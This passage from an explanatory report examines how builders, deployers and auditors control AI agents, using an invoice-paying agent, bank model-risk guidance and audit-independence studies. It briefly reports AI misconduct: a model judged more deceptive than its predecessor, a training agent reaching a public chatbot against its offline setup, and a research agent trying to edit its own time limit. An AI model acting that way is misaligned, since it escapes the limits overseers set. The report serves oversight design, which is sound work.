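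The model had improved in that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. Like the invoice vendor, OpenAI had to choose between an early release and a safer agent, and it accepted the delay.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, since holding back a nearly finished model is expensive. It is weaker evidence of how often they do. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the decision as a rare case. Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports did not identify them. Without knowing the evaluations and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same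 standard to earlier models.

OpenAI also made the decision after a summer of publicised incidents, when another failure could have done unusual damage to its reputation. A builder without that recent history might have shipped after seeing the same results.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A builder can also disclose that it is grading itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured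 work had reached AL5.

Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude grader assigned each category a level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Both the researcher and the grader were versions of the model whose work was being rated.

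Any bias could raise or lower the figure. Sion and April cite evidence that language models favour their own output, so Claude might overstate its role. Anthropic might also benefit from a high figure that impresses investors or a low one that reassures regulators. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

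METR has since checked a related question, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After a review of about 11 weeks, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Research speed and model improvement are different measures, so the two statements do not directly conflict. But METR had seen both the public and private versions of the August report, and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

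Based on benchmark scores alone, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR found 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of models Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's staff, however, estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Anthropic's measurements of itself thus produced both a figure that was probably too high and a report that was too cautious. Readers still have to take much of METR's analysis on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

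### What builders do better

METR could reach its higher estimate only because Anthropic gave it data on unreleased models. A builder has such data from the start, along with its training records and the staff who can explain them. Victoria Westerhoff leads a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. At a 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker, she said that knowing a product helps in finding its dangers. The Hugging Face investigators lacked this familiarity. They thought a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

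Builders can also test for longer. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. The vendor's engineers could test the invoice agent every day for months. Their tests may be fairly good too. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's tests caught most of the faults, and a separate verifier added to the cost.

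Some failures happen long before an outside auditor would arrive. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, as Mint reports. That is slow for an agent that can act in seconds, but an audit just before release could not have stopped it.

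A builder's test results are most convincing when they go against its interests. If the vendor reports that its agent paid a duplicate invoice, the manufacturer has little reason to doubt the report, because the vendor gains nothing by inventing the failure. One such payment is enough to show that the agent has a fault.

A clean result from the vendor's own tests is weaker evidence, because it depends on which invoices the vendor left out, how often it reused the same test invoices and when it set the pass mark. The manufacturer could learn some of this by asking for the full test records. It also needs tests from someone who did not build the agent, to find the cases the vendor never thought of.

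## What the deploying organisation has to control

Complete test records would show the manufacturer how the invoice agent handled the vendor's invoices, but not how it will handle the manufacturer's own, because the vendor runs its tests without the data, permissions, staff and connected systems that the agent will have at work.

The manufacturer's supplier list may include one company under both its old and new names, so a duplicate bill looks like two separate bills. Its IT department may let the agent use a finance account that can also edit bank details. The clerk who receives the exceptions may have two minutes for each. The warehouse may record a delivery when the truck arrives, before anyone opens the boxes. All of these conditions can change after release, for example when the manufacturer buys another company and imports its suppliers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised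 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), even a sound model that produces accurate results can carry high risk if people misapply it.

### From inventory to shutdown

The deployer's first control is an inventory, since it can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) recommends listing every agent in the company, including those that business staff built without telling IT. Vendors also add AI functions to products a company already uses, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out. Each entry should name the agent's owner, its provider and its permissions.

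The deploying organisation also has to control the agent's permissions. The invoice agent needs to read orders, delivery records and invoices, and to prepare payments to existing suppliers. It doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details, so it shouldn't be able to. An agent often logs in through an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. *Control 2.8*, a February 2026 guide to access rules for agents in financial firms, warns that a company which assigns permissions through groups of users may miss these accounts, because they belong to no group. The guide recommends reviewing them separately every quarter.

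Before release, somebody has to approve the agent for a stated purpose. That purpose should be specific enough to test, such as "pays only existing suppliers, and passes any change of bank details to a clerk" rather than "pays invoices accurately". The manufacturer could then run the agent on last year's invoices, and for a few weeks on new ones, without letting it pay anything. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may occasionally have to use a model before validating it, but expects the bank to compensate, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

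The manufacturer needs a cap on the hourly total and a lower cap for new suppliers, as well as a limit on each payment. With only a limit of 10,000 per payment, an agent that handles 150 invoices a day could pay out 1.5 million in a day. The bank or a separate payment program should enforce these caps, because an agent that can edit its own limits may do so. Passi and Singh recount that when a research agent from Sakana AI hit a time limit on its experiments, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

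The log has to let someone reconstruct a payment later. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), this requires recording the agent's inputs and sources, the tools it called, any approvals or overrides, and any changes to the system. The manufacturer should also keep the agent's statement of purpose. Without it, an investigator could see what the agent did but not whether it was authorised to do it, as law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes about banks. The log is also unreliable if staff can alter it unnoticed.

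Monitoring that only checks whether the agent is running will miss the worst failures, since an agent can run smoothly while paying the wrong people. Someone should compare the agent's payments with the bank statement, follow up suppliers' complaints, and examine a sample of the payments the agent did not flag. Acciarri and Sullivan want this monitoring to be continuous, because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next when its inputs change.

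The agent should go back for approval after any significant change. The manufacturer controls some changes, such as a higher payment limit, but may not hear about others. The vendor may rent its model from another company that has no contract with the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's contract with the vendor should require notice when that model changes too. After each change, the manufacturer can rerun the same test invoices and compare the results.

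Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who can halt it, withdraw its credentials and demand that it repeat its work. The manufacturer also needs a way to recover bad payments. It needs clerks who still know how to pay suppliers by hand, because managers may hesitate to stop the agent if every supplier would then go unpaid.

The limits and the shutdown procedure together determine how much the manufacturer can lose. Suppose the hourly cap is 20,000 and the manufacturer takes 2.75 hours to stop the agent, about as long as OpenAI took to stop its training run in September 2026. A faulty agent could then pay out at most 55,000. If nobody noticed for a 40-hour working week, it could pay out up to 800,000.

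### Separating people and actions

The manufacturer has to apply separation of duties both to the people who deploy the agent and to the agent's own actions.

*Control 2.8* divides the work among five people. A developer creates or edits the agent, a reviewer examines it, an approver accepts it, a release manager puts it into use, and a fifth person administers the platform. At the manufacturer, an engineer in the finance department might set up the agent, an experienced accounts clerk might test it, the finance director might approve it, and the IT department might release it. Separating approval from release helps ensure that the version in use is the one the director approved.

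The full scheme applies only to agents that serve the whole enterprise. For an agent that one team shares, the guide requires only that different people create and approve it. It requires no separation for an agent that one person uses for low-risk work.

For the agent's actions, the manufacturer can go through the purchase step by step.

| Action | Who takes it | Reason to keep it from the invoice agent |
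|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | A purchasing clerk, who confirms the details by phone | The agent reads bank details from invoices, which anyone can forge |
| Place the order | The department that needs the goods | The agent could create the order that justifies its own payment |
| Record the delivery | Warehouse staff | The record should come from someone who saw the goods |
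| Match the documents and prepare the payment | The invoice agent | None |
| Release the payment | A payment program with fixed rules, or a manager if the payment is large or unusual | The agent would be approving its own work |

So far the invoice agent has both matched the documents and released the money. The manufacturer can take away the second power without having a clerk check every payment. A simple program that the agent cannot change can release small payments to existing suppliers, and a persuasive note on an invoice won't affect what it releases. The program still relies on the supplier, order and delivery records, so other people have to control those.

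### Agents that each stay within their limits

Suppose the manufacturer gives the invoice agent permission to add suppliers and place orders so that it can clear a backlog. A forged invoice arrives from a company that doesn't exist. The agent creates a supplier record from the invoice, adds the missing order, approves the invoice and pays it. An ordinary permissions review should catch this problem in advance, because the agent's account can do things that no single employee is allowed to do.

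The same fraud can also get through three agents with much narrower permissions:

1. A supplier agent may add suppliers but cannot order or pay. It receives a forged application from a repair company, finds the form complete and creates a record.
2. A purchasing agent may place orders up to 5,000. It receives a forged request that seems to come from a factory manager, and orders repairs for 4,800. Repairs never pass through the warehouse, so it marks the job as done when the supplier reports it finished.
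3. The invoice agent finds that the order, the completion record and the invoice agree, so it approves the invoice and the money goes out.

Each agent stayed within its limits, and a review of any one of them would find nothing wrong. The three records agree only because they all rely on messages from the same fraudster. Clark and Wilson warned about this problem, in which the books balance but do not match the stock in the warehouse.

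Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the consultancy PwC, describe a similar chain that went wrong without any fraud. At an unnamed technology company, one agent handled sales, another recorded revenue, a third updated commissions and a fourth bought outside services. The company paid commissions before anyone had compared them with the full cost of each deal. Over nine months, the commission exceeded the deal's profit in 87 cases. Every access review had passed, and the company found the problem only through a manual check of its margins. Acciarri and Sullivan do not say whether the company is real, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

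One proposed remedy is to test separation of duties across the whole chain of a transaction instead of within each system. A rule that added up all the agents' actions would block every payment, because every payment requires all the steps. One workable version is to count agents as a single actor if they act on each other's output without an independent check. If that actor takes two steps and the company would not let one employee take both, the payment waits until someone outside the chain has checked it.

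In the repair fraud, the three agents count as one actor. That actor has created a supplier, ordered from it and approved its invoice, so the payment stops. A phone call to the factory manager would be an independent check, but a fourth agent that read the same emails would not.

To apply the rule, the company has to trace each payment through every system, back to the day somebody added the supplier, which may be months earlier. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction a shared identifier for this. The company could also test the rule directly by sending a fictitious supplier through a copy of the whole system and seeing whether the copy pays it.

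### Three lines and effective challenge

Large companies often organise their controls around the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the operating staff, who use the agent and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line, monitor it and question its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks.

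At the manufacturer, the accounts department would run the agent, the risk department would question its limits and test results, and internal audit would trace a sample of payments from start to finish. The first two lines are both part of the deployer, and only the third is an auditor. The separation can break down if the risk department is the only one that understands the agent and so chooses its settings, because it then reviews its own work. The three-lines model covers the vendor only through the contract.

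An organisation can have a second line and still ignore it. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) addressed this problem in their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. The regulators thought the incentives would be stronger if the challengers were separate from the developers and if pay and company culture supported the challenge.

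For example, a risk analyst at the manufacturer might discover that the agent pays some split bills twice. Even though she is competent, she has little influence if the finance director can ignore her memo. If her bonus depends on the savings from the agent, she may not write the memo.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. They kept effective challenge and now describe it in terms of expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. They also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. A bank might take this as permission to keep its validators close to its developers, but the regulators also mention conflicting incentives between the two groups as something to manage.

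The new guidance is narrower than the old. The 2011 text had no size threshold and defined a model broadly, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. The 2026 text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face criticism for that alone. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

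The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework in November 2026 for its examiners that addresses agents. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The framework covers most of the deployer's controls described above, including permissions, human review, vendor changes, logs and shutdown, and includes a component on internal audit and independent challenge.

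But this framework isn't binding either. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and it applies only to banks the OCC supervises. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own examination questions in September.

A US bank that deploys an agent at the end of 2026 is therefore not subject to any binding federal model-risk rule written for agents. It still has to obey the laws on lending, payments and money laundering. It can also expect questions from regulators, who in October were asking banks how they limit agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

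### The validation of Bretton AI's agents

Banks often buy agents from vendors, and a vendor may offer an outside review as reassurance. In October 2026, Bretton AI announced that the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin had completed an independent validation of its agents. The agents check new customers' identities, investigate possible money laundering and screen for people and companies under sanctions. Kaufman Rossin examined their accuracy and stability, how well a reader can trace their decisions, and how Bretton monitors and changes them.

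It is unclear who commissioned the validation. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports Bretton's announcement without saying who the client was or who paid. Bretton seems the most likely client, because the validation covered its internal governance and it publicised the result, but this is an inference. A bank that wants to rely on the validation should ask who paid, because a vendor that pays for a review may also influence its scope and decide whether to disclose a bad result.

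A bank can reasonably infer that someone outside Bretton looked at the design of the agents and the procedures around them, which is more than many vendors offer. It can't infer how often the agents are wrong, because the announcement, as The Paypers reports it, gives no error rates. It also can't infer that the agents will work equally well on its own customers. An agent that screens English names accurately may do worse on names that come from Arabic or Russian and have several English spellings.

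Kaufman Rossin also compared Bretton's approach with regulatory guidance, but the federal model-risk guidance in force at the time excluded agents. The regulators had also withdrawn their 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin praised the agents for combining language models with fixed rules and mandatory human review before any final decision. The reviewers may work for the bank, and Kaufman Rossin could not have tested whether each bank's staff have the time and knowledge to disagree with the agent.

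The validation also becomes less useful as the agents change. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's view that a one-time check may not be enough when vendors can change a system's model or instructions. The bank should ask for the full report and ask which version Kaufman Rossin examined, then test the current version on its own past cases. Under the April guidance, outside parties may likewise validate the vendor models it does cover, but the bank should still understand those models and monitor their results.

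### Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will legally require some of these controls for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, managing workers and judging whether people can repay a loan. An agent that only pays invoices would normally fall outside this class.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them.

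Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider and take on a provider's much heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation. This happens in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

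In the third case, the manufacturer could unexpectedly become the invoice agent's provider, even if nobody has changed any code. This would happen if the manufacturer started using the agent to score how well each clerk handles exceptions and used the scores to decide whom to promote, because evaluating workers is a high-risk use. The vendor would then generally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

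Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, a manufacturer that wants its vendor's cooperation should require it in the contract.

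### When separation is slow or staff are few

Managers may object, with some justification, that this separation slows down work the agent was meant to speed up. If clerks spent ten minutes reviewing each of 3,000 invoices a month, the reviews would take 500 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. The clerks would probably also stop reading carefully. The OCC's framework recognises that large numbers of approvals can undermine oversight, so adding more can make the agent less safe.

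The manufacturer can instead review only new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large payments. If these make up 5% of invoices, the reviews take 25 hours a month. Software can enforce many of the other rules almost instantly. In the PwC example, software that compared each commission with the profit on the deal could have stopped the excess payments without delaying the others.

Companies can also reserve the strictest controls for the agents that can do the most harm. The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). They range from tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data to systems with considerable autonomy that could affect customers or finances. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need more control than a sophisticated one that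 only drafts internal documents.

A firm with six employees may not have four people to create, review, approve and release an agent. It can instead use compensating controls, which make up for the missing separation. The owner could personally approve every new supplier and change of bank details, and the bank could refuse payments to anyone not on the owner's list. An outside bookkeeper could receive statements directly from the bank and compare them with the invoices. The firm could also buy a standard agent and leave its settings alone, so that nobody on the staff is both its developer and its user.

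Some of these controls find losses only after they have happened, so the firm also has to limit how much it can lose between checks. If the agent can pay out 2,000 a day and the bookkeeper checks the statements once a month, a fault could cost 44,000 over 22 working days. Weekly checks would limit the loss to 10,000. The owner can still override every control, and a bookkeeper who depends on the owner for work may be reluctant to object.

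## How auditors come to depend on the companies they check

A small firm's bookkeeper may hesitate to object because the owner can hire someone else. Large audit firms can depend on their clients for the same reason, and for several others.

### Five routes to dependence

The company under audit usually chooses its auditor. If the vendor wants a clean report on the invoice agent, it can ask three firms how they would test it and hire the most lenient. Each firm may be honest about its methods, but a firm known for strictness will win less work. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

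The company being audited usually pays the auditor. The fewer other clients the auditor has, the more it depends on that payment. A firm with 50 clients that pay equal fees loses 2% of its income if one leaves, while a firm with three loses a third. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many organisations that assess AI are small, which makes them vulnerable to losing a client.

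An auditor also depends on the vendor for access, because outsiders can't test an unreleased agent without the vendor's permission. The next year, the vendor may offer less time, an older version or no access at all. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, leading AI companies grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

Auditors need access to employees who will answer their questions. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

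The company may also control what the auditor publishes. Its contract may give it a redaction right, which lets it have information removed from a report, or it may keep an unfavourable report to itself. This can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of missing a fault in the invoice agent. If the vendor commissions three separate audits, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The vendor can then publish only a report that missed it.

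Finally, the auditor's staff may hope to work for the company or may own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that some assessors may come from AI companies and that they usually can't sell their shares in those companies for some time. Such employees have a reason to be lenient with the company even if the auditor itself has none. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait for a period before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

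### Tirole's model of collusion

Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models an organisation with three parties. The principal wants a job done well but can't check it. The agent does the job, and the supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. "Agent" here is the economist's word for whoever does the work, not an AI agent. In the invoice example, the manufacturer is the principal, the vendor is Tirole's agent, and the auditor is the supervisor.

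The supervisor sometimes finds evidence and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide evidence but can't forge it. The manufacturer therefore can't tell an auditor who found no fault from one who found a fault and kept quiet, so it can't simply punish silence. It has to make reporting more attractive than anything the vendor would offer. A simple form of the condition is:

R − S ≥ kB

R is what the auditor gains by reporting a fault, and S is what it gains by staying silent, before any favour from the vendor. B is what the vendor gains from the auditor's silence, which is the most it would pay. k is how much the auditor values each unit the vendor spends on the auditor. A consulting contract has a lower k than cash because the auditor must do some work for the money.

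In the earlier example, an adverse report would make the vendor spend 2 million on tests to avoid an expected loss of 1 million, a net loss of 1 million, which is B. Suppose the vendor can reward the auditor only with consulting work, and the auditor keeps 60% of the fee as profit. Then k is 0.6, and the auditor must gain at least 0.6 million more by reporting than by staying silent. The manufacturer could offer a bonus of that size for each proven fault. If auditors found such a fault in one audit in ten, the bonus would cost an average of 60,000 per audit.

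The manufacturer could also make it riskier for the auditor to stay silent. If someone re-examined 20% of audits and always found what the auditor had hidden, a penalty of 3 million would work as well as the bonus. Actual penalties can be much smaller. Scholl mentions in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. If the example is in dollars, a fine of that size would deter the auditor only if the chance of getting caught were above 80%.

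A ban on consulting work would lower k. The last option is to lower B by giving the vendor less to gain from hiding a fault. For instance, the manufacturer could agree to share the cost of any delay.

The model works best when a third party can check the evidence, such as a bank record of a duplicate payment. An auditor's opinion that the vendor has a poor safety culture is harder to verify. Tirole argues that the principal can't use the supervisor's reports at all if nobody can verify them. An auditor who can invent faults could threaten an honest vendor with a false report.

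Later work qualifies the model in both directions. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studies a supervisor who monitors effort and finds that the possibility of collusion does not make the principal worse off if the reports are hard evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking, which leaves no evidence to hide. An AI company could get a similar result without a bribe by agreeing with its auditor on a narrow audit, for example one that tests whether the invoice agent reads totals correctly but not who can change bank details.

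An auditor can come to depend on a client without making any deal with it. It may give the client the benefit of the doubt without noticing, because it hopes to keep the business. Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, changing how auditors are chosen and paid might achieve little.

### The Gujarat experiment

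An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure what they release into the air and water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for some factories but not others.

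The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. The economists concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

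The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. The economists assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
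4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. Comparing the colleges' readings with the auditors' showed how often the auditors had misreported.

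| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The new system cut the share of readings falsely reported as within the limit by about 80%.

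Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining. The change in these firms' reports under different incentives also suggests that auditors can be impartial even when they have client relationships. The result is less certain when the comparison is limited to firms that worked under both systems and takes the colleges' readings into account (p = 0.12).

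About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

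The cleanup came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to accurate audits only when they expected the regulator to act on them.

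The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the same factories received every part. Linking auditors' pay to accuracy may have contributed, since reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the link took effect, though something else may have changed then too. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-measured also became more accurate at factories under the old system, which suggests that re-measurement helped by itself.

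The economists expected the parts to work much better together. An auditor could return extra pay to the factory as a kickback if nobody checked the readings. If factories chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. A regulator that set up only the central fund therefore couldn't count on Gujarat's results.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures tentative, and the estimate of what it cost to reduce pollution is incomplete. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might start colluding with the people who re-measure their work.

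Some AI audits could use the same method. A second auditor could rerun a random 20% of the test invoices on the same version of the agent and compare the results. Judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate would be harder to check this way, because two honest auditors may disagree.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies depended on banks much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. According to Scholl, if an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency.

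Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how rating agencies' dependence on the companies they rate affected their ratings. In one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

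In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them up front. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine the agencies every year and made them easier to sue. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea. The SEC never adopted it, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

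The Dodd-Frank Act's stricter rules seem to have made credit rating agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. In a 2015 paper, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Act, corporate bond ratings were lower, more warnings were false, and investors learned less from downgrades. An AI auditor who faces penalties only for passing bad agents might likewise become too cautious and fail good ones.

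Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors develop better methods. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for factories but could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a partial answer.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both at risk. Enron's chief accounting officer had also worked at Andersen. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's other clients soon left the firm.

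The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed several of these ties. It banned auditors from selling most consulting to audit clients and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, and a member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms.

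There is some evidence that the inspections work. Some foreign governments barred the Board's inspectors, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who were subject to inspection with those who were not. The auditors subject to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. Their clients still paid them, so inspection seems to help even when auditors depend on their clients for money.

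Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of this. Italy has required it for decades. In a 2015 study of Italian companies, Cameran and colleagues found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change. The outgoing firm charged about 7% more than usual in its last year, and the new firm charged less at first but more later.

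Rotation also doesn't stop an auditor from being lenient to attract the next client. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors misreported anyway. A new auditor could need a long time to learn how an AI company works, since the Hugging Face investigators were still correcting a basic misunderstanding on their third visit to OpenAI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business.

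### Boeing's staff and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing selected, paid and promoted them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A 2020 report on the crashes by a US House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure.

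That December, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for this role and prohibited interference with their work. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

An AI company's internal audit team is in a similar position. The board could approve each auditor's appointment, but this would not protect them much if the managers they check set the auditors' salaries.

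### Who pays AI evaluators

Payment is the most obvious form of dependence. The nonprofit METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model.

Donors fund METR. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but the comparison is rough because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR had told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments are nearly five times the combined $15 million, so METR could probably offend any one company without running short of money.

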